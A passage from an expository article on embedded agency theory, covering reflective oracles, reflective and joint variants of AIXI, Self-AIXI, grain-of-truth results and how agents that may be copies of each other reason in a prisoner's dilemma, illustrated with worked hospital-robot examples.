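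4. Because a program prints the sequence, the computable hypotheses include one that gives every such string a probability of 1.
5. To dominate that hypothesis, $P$ would need a constant $c > 0$ with $P(x_{1:n}) \ge c$ for every $n$. But $2^{-n}$ eventually falls below any such constant. If $c$ is one in a million, this happens after 20 symbols.

So no computable predictor dominates all the computable hypotheses. Solomonoff's predictor does dominate them, so it can't be computable. (A program can't always tell whether a probability is exactly one half, but it can compute the probability to within 0.01 and print a symbol whose probability is at most 0.51. The proof works equally well with $0.51^n$.)

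The sequence that defeats a predictor can be very simple. Laplace's rule, an old method of estimating probabilities from counts, gives a 1 the probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ 1s in $n$ symbols. The program then prints the following:

| Step | 1s so far | Probability of a 1 | Symbol printed | Probability of that symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
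| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 5 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 3 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The sequence is just 10 repeated forever, yet Laplace's rule never gives the next symbol more than an even chance.

### Why a stronger oracle doesn't solve the problem

Solomonoff's mixture $M$ is a semimeasure that a program can approximate from below. But an agent that acts on the mixture needs conditional probabilities such as $M(x1)/M(x)$, the probability that 1 follows $x$. A program's estimates of $M(x1)$ and $M(x)$ rise as it keeps computing, but their ratio can rise or fall. If the estimates go from 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.21 and 0.7, the ratio drops from 0.5 to 0.3. AIXI's actions depend on such ratios, so a world that contains another AIXI is outside AIXI's hypothesis space.

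A designer might try giving the hypotheses more computing power by adding an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A halting oracle reports whether any given program ever stops. Programs with a halting oracle could compute Solomonoff's next-symbol probabilities, so the designer could admit all of these programs as hypotheses. But the agent would then have to be a mixture over this larger class, and the diagonal argument would apply again. For any predictor that a program with a halting oracle can compute, another such program can compute its predictions and print the opposite. The new mixture would therefore need a stronger oracle, which reports whether programs *with a halting oracle* stop. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) notes that the same problem arises with any deterministic oracle.

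The same problem arises in games. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) describe matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that have unlimited computing power and know each other's code. If the first player chooses heads and the second predicts this, the second chooses tails. But if the first predicts that, it also chooses tails, contradicting the assumption that it chose heads. Simulation doesn't help, because each program would have to simulate the other simulating it, and neither would ever finish.

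### An oracle that can answer at random

In game theory, the solution to matching pennies is for each player to choose at random, with even odds. Fallenstein and colleagues build a similar kind of randomness into an oracle. Their reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program $T$ outputs a 1 greater than $p$?", where $T$ may consult the same oracle. For programs that always output a 0 or a 1, it follows three rules:

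- If the probability is greater than $p$, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is less than $p$, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly $p$, it may answer at random, with any odds.

A contrarian program queries the oracle about whether the program itself outputs a 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if the answer is no. (A standard technique lets a program refer to its own code.) The table shows what happens for different ways the oracle might answer.

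| Chance that the oracle answers yes | Chance that the program outputs a 1 | Answer that the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Always no |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Always no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes or no, at random |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Always yes |
| 0 | 1 | Always yes |

Only the middle row is consistent, so every reflective oracle must answer this question with even odds. Other questions can require different odds. If the program asks whether the probability is greater than 0.3 and then does the opposite, the oracle must answer yes 70% of the time. If the program asks the original question 99 times and goes against the majority, it still outputs a 1 exactly half the time, because each answer has even odds.

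Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can follow these rules for all programs at once, but their proof doesn't show how to construct one. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an algorithm for this. It lists all possible questions. At stage $k$, it proposes answers to the first $k$ of them, with probabilities rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. It then runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps and checks that no answer breaks the rules. If none of the available answers work, it revises earlier ones. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the algorithm revises any given answer only finitely often, though it never indicates that an answer is final. This makes the oracle limit computable. Nobody can use a reflective oracle to decide in general whether programs halt, because its random answers leave out some of the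 information needed.

The oracle has more freedom when a program sometimes runs forever. Suppose a program outputs a 1 with probability 0.5, outputs a 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise never stops. The oracle has to answer yes for any $p$ below 0.5 and no for any $p$ above 0.7. Under the stricter of the two definitions, it switches from yes to no at a single point in between. If that point is 0.6, the oracle treats the program as if it outputs a 1 with probability 0.6 and a 0 with probability 0.4.

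The oracle thus turns every semimeasure into an ordinary probability distribution, so there is no missing probability to interpret as death or ignorance. A designer who wants such an agent to consider its own death has to include an explicit death percept, which a computable world can provide.

### Choosing an action among equals

An agent can also use the oracle to make decisions. Suppose its utilities lie between 0 and 1, and let $u_1$ and $u_0$ be the expected utilities of its two possible actions. Fallenstein and colleagues define a program that outputs a 1 with probability

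$$\frac{u_1 - u_0 + 1}{2}$$

This is greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether it is greater than 1/2, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if the answer is no. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm. The agent never has to simulate the world, which might contain another agent trying to simulate the first.

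In the hospital, suppose each robot can either go to a stretcher that takes two robots to carry, or fetch supplies alone. Going to the stretcher is worth 1 if the partner goes too and 0 if it doesn't. Fetching supplies is worth 0.4. If the partner goes to the stretcher with probability $r$, the robot's program outputs a 1 with probability $(r - 0.4 + 1)/2$, which is greater than 1/2 when $r$ is greater than 0.4. But $r$ is itself the chance that the oracle answers yes to the partner's question. Three patterns of answers are consistent:

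- Both robots always go to the stretcher.
- Both always fetch supplies.
- Each goes to the stretcher 40% of the time.

These are the Nash equilibria of the game, the combinations of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only its own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium has a reflective oracle that leads to it. So the choice of oracle can determine whether anyone in the hospital moves the patient.

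### Reflective AIXI

*Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) applies this idea to AIXI because real agents, unlike AIXI, are never more powerful than the world they are part of. In its reflective version of AIXI, the hypotheses are programs that can consult a reflective oracle.

Leike and colleagues prove that the Bayesian mixture over this space, completed by the oracle, belongs to the space and dominates every hypothesis in it. The diagonal argument rules out this combination for computable predictors. To see how it is possible here, suppose a 20-bit program queries the oracle on whether the mixture gives a 1 a probability greater than one half, then prints the opposite. Whenever the mixture assigns one symbol a higher probability, the program prints the other, and the mixture loses more than 1 bit. But dominance limits the mixture's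 total disadvantage against this program to 20 bits, so this happens on fewer than 20 steps on average. On all the other steps, the mixture gives exactly even odds and the oracle may answer at random. The same limit forces those random answers toward even odds in the long run, so the program behaves much like a fair coin.

A predictor inside its own hypothesis space can also learn patterns that ordinary Solomonoff induction can miss. Kusum describes a sequence in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. The ordinary Solomonoff mixture can fail to learn the repetition. For the reflective predictor, Kusum shows that the hypothesis space contains every hypothesis computable from the predictor's forecasts. One such hypothesis copies the previous bit at even positions and uses the predictor's own probabilities at odd ones.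 The predictor therefore dominates this hypothesis, and because the two always agree at odd positions, their losses differ only at even ones. If the hypothesis takes 20 bits to describe, the predictor loses at most 20 bits on all the even-numbered bits combined, and its predictions there converge on the truth.

### A grain of truth

In game theory, a player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give some probability to the strategies the other players actually use. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs have this property. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players who don't know which of those strategies they face.

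Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In one class of strategies, a player cooperates until a set round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best strategy for a Bayesian player who expects an opponent from this class is also in the class, so the property holds. If the class also includes tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best strategy may no longer be in the class. This is typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

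With a reflective oracle, the property holds for a much larger class. Leike and colleagues prove that a Bayesian agent's best policy is computable with the oracle for any prior that a program can approximate from below. The hypothesis space therefore includes worlds that contain such agents, even agents that use the same hypothesis space and are as powerful as the one considering them. For ideal agents, this meets one condition of Bensinger's claim, because the agent still has a usable prior and decision rule with the wider hypothesis space.

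But including the true world doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn about it. In another example from Leike and colleagues, two Bayesian agents whose priors include the true world play matching pennies without knowing the rules or that they have an opponent. One repeats heads, heads, tails. The other wins when the coins differ, but it always plays heads, so it wins only a third of the rounds. It could win every round by playing tails, tails, heads, but it never tries this because its prior gives a high probability to worlds in which any departure from its current policy leads to zero reward forever. If that probability is 90%, its expected reward from departing is at most 0.1 per round, compared with the 0.33 it already gets. The first agent has a similar prior and never discovers that it could win every round by always playing heads.

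### Learning in known and unknown games

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, extend these results in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024). They concede that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They define a class containing every strategy that a program can compute with a given reflective oracle. The class includes all ordinary computable strategies and the best strategies of Bayesian players who consider every strategy in the class possible.

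One result covers repeated games in which each player knows its own payoffs and sees everyone's moves. If all players are Bayesian and their beliefs cover the whole class, their play almost certainly ends up staying close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy. In matching pennies, if the players care mainly about the current round, they end up choosing heads about half the time. Although a Bayesian player never needs to randomize, the oracle introduces randomness when it breaks ties between equally good actions.

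Earlier theorems had suggested that such a result might be impossible. John Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can meet a certain set of conditions. One condition is that every randomized strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart, also in the class, that only makes moves that the randomized one makes with at least some minimum probability. The reflective class avoids Nachbar's result because it fails this condition. It includes a strategy that does the opposite of the first program in a list on the first move, the opposite of the second program on the second move, and so on. Every deterministic strategy in the class conflicts with this strategy on some move, so none can be its counterpart.

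Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved a different result, for games with a small random number added to each payoff. Exact ties then almost never occur, so rational players don't randomize, and they either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues answer that arbitrary real numbers can't occur in their class, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

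Their most general result concerns players who don't know the game and may not even know that other players exist. These players use Thompson sampling instead of always taking the action with the highest expected reward. Each player picks a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current belief in that hypothesis, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The agent in the earlier example would sometimes try tails, because about one in ten of the hypotheses it picked would say that tails is safe. In any computable game, the probability that each player is within $\varepsilon$ of its best possible response approaches 1 over time.

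This guarantee has several conditions:

- Every player has to use a strategy that learns as Thompson sampling does.
- All the players have to use the same oracle.
- The weights in each player's prior must sum to exactly 1, and a program must be able to compute them to any accuracy. Solomonoff's usual weights don't meet this condition. Weights of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on for the programs in a fixed list do.
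- The players need only learn to respond well in situations that actually arise. They may respond badly in situations that never come up.

The guarantee is also weak when mistakes are permanent, because it compares a player with the best it could do from its current position. Suppose a robot gives a 5% probability to a world in which dropping an anvil on itself earns the maximum reward. With Thompson sampling, it has about a 64% chance of picking that world at least once in 20 tries if its beliefs don't change, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent might avoid the anvil. If the anvil destroys the robot and its reward is zero from then on, no policy could do better from that point, so the robot still counts as playing optimally.

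Leike and colleagues' oracle makes these strategies limit computable, whereas *On the Computability of AIXI* shows that AIXI is not. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They write that its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would handle self-improvement. Trouble with self-improvement is one of the three failures Bensinger attributed to AIXI.

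### Does the agent need to be in its own hypothesis space?

One of three AIXI specialists who commented anonymously on Bensinger's posts denied that the problems he raised require AIXI to be in its own hypothesis space. According to this specialist, AIXI only has to learn how its observations and rewards depend on its past observations and actions. Suppose someone rewires a robot in cycle 718 so that the command for the left arm moves the right one. AIXI's hypothesis space already includes this environment because it is computable. If the change followed no computable rule, AIXI couldn't learn it, but neither could any computable agent. The specialist also suspected that no agent, including a person, can fully understand itself, but admitted having no formal version of this claim.

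The reply is convincing as long as everything outside the agent is computable. Any rival that people could build would be a computable program, so AIXI could model it. The reply doesn't cover a world with a second AIXI, because no computable environment behaves like AIXI.

Real machines face a smaller version of the problem that two AIXIs would have. A robot that can only simulate programs shorter than itself can't simulate a copy of itself, and a factory might make thousands of copies. Hutter's computable variant of AIXI, AIXItl, has this problem because it considers only programs up to a fixed length and, as Bensinger points out, is itself longer than that. The theorems about reflective oracles don't solve this version of the problem, because they assume agents with unlimited computing power.

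The specialist's suspicion about self-understanding also looks too strong if understanding means having accurate probabilities. Reflective oracles show that an agent can assign consistent probabilities to its own behavior, although the contrarian program shows that it can't always have a definite answer.

### Whose oracle?

The convergence theorems assume that all players consult the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and hard to justify.

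Suppose one of the two hospital robots has an oracle that leads to the equilibrium in which both go to the stretcher, while the other's oracle leads to the equilibrium in which both fetch supplies. Both oracles follow the rules, and each robot is certain that its partner will make the same choice it does. But the first robot waits at the stretcher and gets 0, while the second fetches supplies and gets 0.4.

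If the robots meet repeatedly, the first will soon learn that its partner always fetches supplies, because that strategy is computable without an oracle and every reflective oracle's class includes such strategies. But Wyeth and colleagues point out that any probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle. A partner with a different oracle could therefore follow a strategy that no program with the first robot's oracle can reproduce. That strategy would be outside the first robot's hypothesis space, so the robot's beliefs would no longer be guaranteed to contain a grain of truth.

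Wyeth and colleagues suggest that a shared oracle might be more plausible for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. One agent can also reasonably use the same oracle to predict both the world and its own actions. The results should still hold if the real world doesn't use an oracle, as long as the hypothesis space includes that world. Assuming a shared oracle is hardest to defend for independent agents with no common design or history, whose behavior would be the most useful to predict.

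### What the agent can now prefer

Reflective AIXI, as Leike and colleagues define it, still maximizes a sum of rewards. It can represent a partner as capable as itself, but if its own percepts are the same either way, it is indifferent to whether the partner stays with a dying patient or walks away.

The agents in *Reflective Oracles* don't have this limitation. Each of their hypotheses is a program that simulates a world and returns a description of what happened, and the utility function scores that description. The designer could assign 1 to a world in which the partner stays with the patient and 0.3 to one in which it leaves. Suppose the robot can send a message that raises the chance of the partner staying from 50% to 90%, but sending it lowers utility by 0.1. The higher chance of staying adds 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 to expected utility, which is more than 0.1, so the robot sends the message.

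Mennen's utility-maximizing version of AIXI could already have a preference like this about a partner that runs an ordinary program. But if the partner is as powerful as the agent, no program in AIXI's hypothesis space describes it, so the preference would never affect a decision. To care about what equally powerful agents do, an agent therefore needs both the wider hypothesis space and a utility function that depends on what they do. Fallenstein and colleagues also keep utilities between 0 and 1, so the expected values always exist.

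The designer still has to locate the partner in each hypothesis, just as a designer whose utility function is about patients has to locate the patients. Fallenstein and colleagues count it as an advantage that their agents treat other players as an ordinary part of the world, like rocks or clouds. But this means a world program doesn't have to label which of its parts are agents.

The world program doesn't have to label the robot either. Fallenstein and colleagues assume the agent has a separate model of what would happen if it took each action, so it never has to find its own decision among the world's events.

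## What changes when the agent predicts its own actions as part of the world?

The most direct way to make AIXI part of the world it models is to have its hypotheses predict its actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study such an agent, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. It uses Solomonoff's mixture to predict its whole history of actions and percepts, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, as one sequence. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that such an agent would fail.

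### How an action becomes evidence

Suppose joint AIXI has a history $h$ and is considering an action $a$. Each hypothesis $\nu_i$ gives a probability to the history followed by that action, and joint AIXI predicts the next percept $e$ with

$$P(e \mid ha) = \sum_i w_i(ha)\,\nu_i(e \mid ha), \qquad w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(ha)}$$

where $w_i$ is the prior weight. Because the action appears in the weights, a hypothesis that expected $a$ gains weight before any percept arrives. In AIXI, only percepts change the weights.

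Suppose a hospital robot assigns a 10% probability to a hidden battery fault, which would reduce its reward by 10 units. Recharging earns 1 unit and has no effect on the fault. The robot's program recharges 90% of the time in worlds with a fault and 20% of the time in worlds without one. If joint AIXI recharges, the probability it assigns to the fault rises to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.18), or one third. If it keeps working, the probability falls to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.72), or about 1.4%.

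| Action | Chance of a fault (AIXI) | Expected reward (AIXI) | Chance of a fault (joint AIXI) | Expected reward (joint AIXI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 10% | **0** | 33% | −2.33 |
| Carry on | 10% | −1 | 1.4% | **−0.14** |

AIXI recharges, but joint AIXI doesn't, because it follows a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends whichever action would be the best news if you learned you had taken it. Causal decision theory considers only the action's effects, so it recommends recharging. That looks like the better choice here, because the robot that doesn't recharge gives up a unit of reward just to avoid seeing evidence of a fault. The difference disappears if the robot's history already shows how it makes its choices. Recharging would then be equally likely in both kinds of world, so the robot's belief in a fault would stay at 10% whether or not it recharged.

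Wyeth and Hutter also describe a compromise in which each hypothesis predicts percepts as in joint AIXI, but only percepts change its weight. The resulting mixture dominates both joint AIXI's predictor, which is one of its hypotheses, and AIXI's usual mixture. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that the compromise gives some weight to both decision theories but evaluates them by causal standards.

### A world that copies the last action

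In the simplest world Wyeth and Hutter consider, each percept is a reward of 0 or 1 that equals the agent's last action. If a 20-bit program describes this copying rule, AIXI's total log loss in predicting its percepts is at most 20 bits, whatever actions it takes, because its hypotheses don't have to predict those actions.

Joint AIXI has no such guarantee, because Solomonoff's mixture can fail to learn the repetition in the sequence of paired bits described earlier. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved this in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011). The mixture infinitely often gives the repeated bit a probability below some fixed level less than 1. Kusum explains that the proof uses the mixture's own predictions to choose the odd-numbered bits. In joint AIXI's history, the odd-numbered bits are the actions and the even-numbered ones are the percepts.

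Dominance doesn't prevent this, because it limits only the total loss. Suppose a 20-bit hypothesis models the actions as coin flips and the percepts as copies of them. Over $n$ rounds it loses $n$ bits on the actions and nothing on the percepts, so the mixture loses at most $n + 20$ bits overall. The mixture could stay within that limit forever while losing 0.7 bits on each action and 0.3 bits on each percept. A loss of 0.3 bits means the mixture gives the correct percept a probability of only about 81%.

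If joint AIXI's predictor gives the correct percept a probability of at most 0.9 on 44 occasions, its probability for the whole series of percepts falls below 1%. With infinitely many such occasions, that probability tends to zero, whereas AIXI's probability for the same percepts never falls below $2^{-20}$. Joint AIXI's predictor therefore doesn't dominate AIXI's, although joint AIXI's hypotheses describe more of the world.

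### Repairing the predictor by normalization

Normalization scales up the mixture's probabilities for the next bit so that they add up to 1. If the mixture gives 0.81 to the correct percept and 0.01 to the wrong one, normalization raises the correct percept's probability to 0.81/0.82, or about 99%.

Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalized mixture learns any computable rule that determines some of the bits from the earlier ones, as long as a program can recognize which bits the rule determines. The other bits can follow any pattern, even one an adversary designs. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that a normalized version of joint AIXI's predictor learns every deterministic environment in its class, provided the percepts never stop.

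The two theorems together also show how the unnormalized mixture fails on the adversarial sequence. The normalized probability of the correct percept tends to 1, so the unnormalized mixture must eventually give the wrong percept almost no probability. Its remaining errors consist of missing probability. If the agent interprets that missing probability as death, it will keep predicting that the copying world might be about to end. Normalization avoids this, but like a reflective oracle, it leaves no missing probability to represent death.

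Wyeth and Hutter doubt that normalization works equally well for environments that involve chance, though they regard this as an open problem.

### Would the agent choose such actions?

The failure requires a very particular series of actions that confuses the predictor, but joint AIXI chooses its actions to gain reward. In the copying world, it might soon find that pressing 1 earns reward and press only 1 from then on. The rest of the history would then be all 1s. A short program can print such a history, so even the unnormalized mixture would learn to predict it.

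This can't be assumed in general. Joint AIXI's actions depend on its predictions, as the adversary's actions do, and no hypothesis in its space reproduces how it chooses its actions. Wyeth and Hutter treat joint AIXI's actions as adversarial because they have no useful guarantee about them. They don't know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

Reflective AIXI avoids this difficulty because its own way of choosing actions is inside its hypothesis space.

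### Learning rules that cover only part of the world

The reflective predictor described earlier learns the copying rule even when the actions are adversarial. Kusum extends this result to rules that only limit a probability. In the hospital, a rule might be that each alarm has a 60% to 80% chance of being genuine, with no prediction about anything else. This is an incomplete model, which constrains some features of the world and leaves the rest open, so many probability distributions are compatible with it.

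To state the result, let $l(h)$ and $u(h)$ be the lowest and highest probabilities that the rule allows for a 1 after the history $h$. Where the rule makes no prediction, they are 0 and 1. Let $\xi(1 \mid h)$ be the predictor's forecast and let $d_t$ be its distance from the permitted interval at step $t$, which is zero if the forecast lies inside. If a program can compute both limits, then under every compatible distribution

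$$E\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^2\Bigr] \;\le\; \frac{(K + C)\ln 2}{2}$$

where $K$ is the length of the rule in bits and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. The distance from the interval almost surely tends to zero.

The proof compares the predictor with a corrected version of itself:

1. The corrected version uses the predictor's forecast if the rule allows it and otherwise moves it to the nearest permitted value. If the forecast for a genuine alarm is 0.5, it uses 0.6.
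2. This version is in the hypothesis space, because a program can compute it from the rule and the predictor's forecasts. By dominance, its total advantage is at most $(K + C)\ln 2$, measured in natural logarithms.
3. Each violation of the rule uses up part of that total. If alarms are genuine 60% of the time, using 0.6 instead of 0.5 gains $0.6\ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4\ln(0.4/0.5)$, or about 0.0201, on average. A higher true probability within the interval would make the gain larger.

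In general, an error of size $d$ gives the corrected version an average gain of at least $2d^2$. For a rule of 1,000 bits, including the constant, these average gains can total at most $1{,}000 \ln 2$, or about 693. Each error larger than 0.1 adds at least 0.02 to the total, so the expected number of such errors is at most $693.15/0.02$, or about 34,657. This limit doesn't depend on how long the agent lives, but it doesn't determine when the errors happen, so the last one could come very late.

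If the rule predicts each bit with certainty, the same comparison gives a much lower limit. Each time the correct bit gets a probability below 0.9, that adds at least 0.152 bits to the loss. A total loss of 1,000 bits therefore allows at most 6,578 such errors. This limit holds on every sequence that obeys the rule, not just on average.

If a rule involves chance but gives an exact probability, the interval shrinks to a point. For example, if a sensor is right 90% of the time, the reflective predictor's probability for a correct reading converges to 0.9, whatever process generates the rest of the history. This answers a question for reflective predictors that Lattimore and colleagues left open about the ordinary normalized mixture. Kusum notes that the original question remains unresolved.

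An agent that plans must forecast more than one bit ahead. For events that depend on the next $m$ bits, the limit is roughly $m$ times as large. With the same 1,000-bit allowance and $m = 10$, the expected number of errors above 0.1 is at most about 348,000.

Kusum also proves a form of calibration that holds on every sequence. If the predictor infinitely often assigns a probability of about 0.7 to the next bit being 1, then about 70% of those bits are 1s in the long run. When the sequence includes actions, this applies to the agent's forecasts of its own behavior. An agent that keeps assigning probability 0.7 to choosing the stretcher can't go on choosing it 90% of the time.

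### Self-AIXI and planning one step at a time

Joint AIXI predicts its actions but doesn't use those predictions when it plans. Like AIXI, it assumes that it will take the best available action at every later step. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), instead assumes that it will do whatever it predicts it will do. It has one mixture $\xi$ over environments and another mixture $\zeta$ over its own possible policies. After history $h$, it chooses

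$$a = \arg\max_{a} Q_{\xi,\zeta}(h, a)$$

where $Q_{\xi,\zeta}(h,a)$ is the reward it expects from taking $a$ now and then acting as $\zeta$ predicts.

Suppose a robot can get a reward of 0.5 by cleaning a corridor, or go to the basement, where one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing. It knows which button is the right one, but its model of itself gives only a 30% chance that it will press it. The basement then has an expected reward of 0.3, so the robot cleans the corridor, whereas AIXI would go to the basement. On other days the robot starts in the basement, where planning one step ahead is enough to choose the right button. After it has seen itself press that button many times, its predicted chance of doing so rises to 90%, and it starts choosing the basement over the corridor.

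Each improvement in the agent's behavior eventually becomes part of its self-model, which lets the next choice build on it. Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's behavior converges to AIXI's. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out, the proof requires that the agent's mixture over policies covers its actual policy, and Catt and colleagues didn't show that such a mixture exists. Later work with reflective oracles supplied one.

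Self-predictions could help with the third kind of scenario that Bensinger found missing from AIXI, in which the agent's thinking is a physical process that can go wrong. Suppose a robot gains 1 unit of reward by taking a shortcut past a strong magnet, but the magnet has a 90% chance of scrambling its later commands. Good commands would earn another 10 units and scrambled ones only 2. An agent that assumes it will always choose the best command values the shortcut at 11 and the long way round at 10, so it takes the shortcut. An agent that uses its self-predictions values the shortcut at 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.8 and goes the long way round.

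The robot still needs a reason to expect that magnets scramble its commands, and it can't safely learn this by trying. The convergence theorems don't cover the damage, since they assume that the agent's procedure chooses every action.

Self-AIXI also learns about its own policy only from its actions, and about the environment only from its percepts. In the battery example, it would learn from recharging that it is the kind of robot that recharges, but nothing about the battery. It would therefore recharge, as AIXI does.

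### Reasoning about copies of oneself

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines self-prediction with joint beliefs. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that describes the agent's behavior together with everything around it. The agent can then treat its own choices as evidence about other agents, which makes sense if they may share its design. For example, two robots might run the same software, or their designers might have reached the same solution independently.

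Whether an agent predicts its own actions as part of the world matters in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents each receive 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 3 and the other receives 0. Under causal decision theory, each agent should defect, because neither agent's choice affects the other's. But if an agent is certain that its opponent is an exact copy, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and each agent receives more from mutual cooperation.

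In the paper's main example, two agents don't know whether they are copies of each other. They play repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each assigns a prior probability $\alpha$ to the other being a copy and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is drawn independently from the same prior.

Let $c$ be the probability the agent currently assigns to its opponent being a copy of itself, and let $q$ be the chance that an unrelated opponent cooperates. Cooperating is worth $2c + 2(1-c)q$, and defecting is worth $1 + 2(1-c)q$. The difference is $2c - 1$, so the agent cooperates when it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to be a copy.

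Suppose both have defected for $k$ rounds, and let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy defects that often against a defector. An unrelated pair requires two such policies and a pair of copies requires only one, so

$$c = \frac{\alpha m_k}{\alpha m_k + (1-\alpha)m_k^2} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)m_k}$$

Every round in which both make the same move therefore supports the copy hypothesis. In the following example, $\alpha$ is 10%, policies that always defect against a defector have 5% of the prior weight, and each round eliminates half of the remaining weight.

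| Rounds of mutual defection | $m_k$ | Belief in a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | Defect |
| 1 | 0.525 | 17% | Defect |
| 2 | 0.288 | 28% | Defect |
| 3 | 0.169 | 40% | Defect |
| 4 | 0.109 | 50.4% | Cooperate |

Both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. If persistent defectors had 20% of the prior weight instead of 5%, the belief in a copy would never exceed 36% and the agents would defect forever. In general, cooperation requires $\alpha > m_\infty/(1+m_\infty)$, where $m_\infty$ is the prior weight of persistent defectors.

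The result also requires the agents to actually be copies, with the same priors and the same way of breaking ties, so that they always make the same move. They also know the payoffs and see each other's actions. If one cooperated while the other defected, this would immediately refute the copy hypothesis, and the cooperator would return to defecting. An unrelated opponent could exploit the agent by imitating it until it cooperated and then defecting, but only once.

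*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses simplicity to defend a large $\alpha$. If one robot takes 1,000 bits to describe, two copies of it take only slightly more, while two unrelated robots of the same complexity take about 2,000. Each pair of copies is therefore far more probable than a typical unrelated pair. But there are vastly more unrelated pairs, so the argument gives a reason to give copies significant weight but doesn't show that $\alpha$ is large enough.

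An agent can also cooperate without predicting itself. In another of the paper's examples, an ordinary Bayesian agent gives probability $\alpha$ to a world that copies its action, much like the world that defeated joint AIXI's predictor. Two such agents also end up cooperating, under the same condition on $\alpha$, but each falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other's. An agent that predicts itself can instead cooperate because it correctly treats its choice as evidence about what a copy will do.

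Evidential reasoning also has trouble with actions the agent is sure it won't take. To predict the result of defecting, the agent divides by its probability of defecting, which can't be zero. The paper therefore requires every action to keep some probability, or defines the missing prediction as a limit. Suppose an agent expects mutual cooperation with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and mutual defection with probability $\varepsilon$. However small $\varepsilon$ is, the agent predicts that if it defects, the other player will too, so it cooperates. If it instead assigned probability $\varepsilon$ to a world in which it defects alone, it would expect a payoff of 3 from defecting, and would defect. So the agent's choice can depend on beliefs that its experience hardly tests.

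In repeated games, agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent plays its best response to its own beliefs and what happens doesn't contradict those beliefs. In more general environments, where agents also have to learn their rewards, this equilibrium condition restricts behavior very little. The paper proves that any set of deterministic policies forms such an equilibrium under some beliefs, because beliefs about untried actions can stay wrong, as they did for the matching-pennies players.

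### A predictor that can consult itself

These results require a hypothesis space that includes the agents themselves. Reflective oracles can provide one, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* constructs an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Its hypotheses are programs that can query an oracle about the predictions of the mixture over all such programs. A typical query is whether the mixture gives the next bit more than a 60% chance of being 1. As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random only if the probability is exactly 60%.

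This definition is circular because the answers affect what the programs do, and the programs determine the mixture. The paper proves that a consistent set of answers exists. The proof requires each program to work out, before each output bit and without consulting the oracle, how many questions it may ask. Programs can still read forecasts to any fixed precision, since each question can halve the range in which a probability lies, and ten questions locate it within about 0.001.

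The choice between the two constructions involves several tradeoffs:

- A reflective oracle fills in missing probability in a way that needn't reflect the simplicity of the programs. The reflective universal inductor leaves it missing, so a designer again has to decide whether it means death or ignorance.
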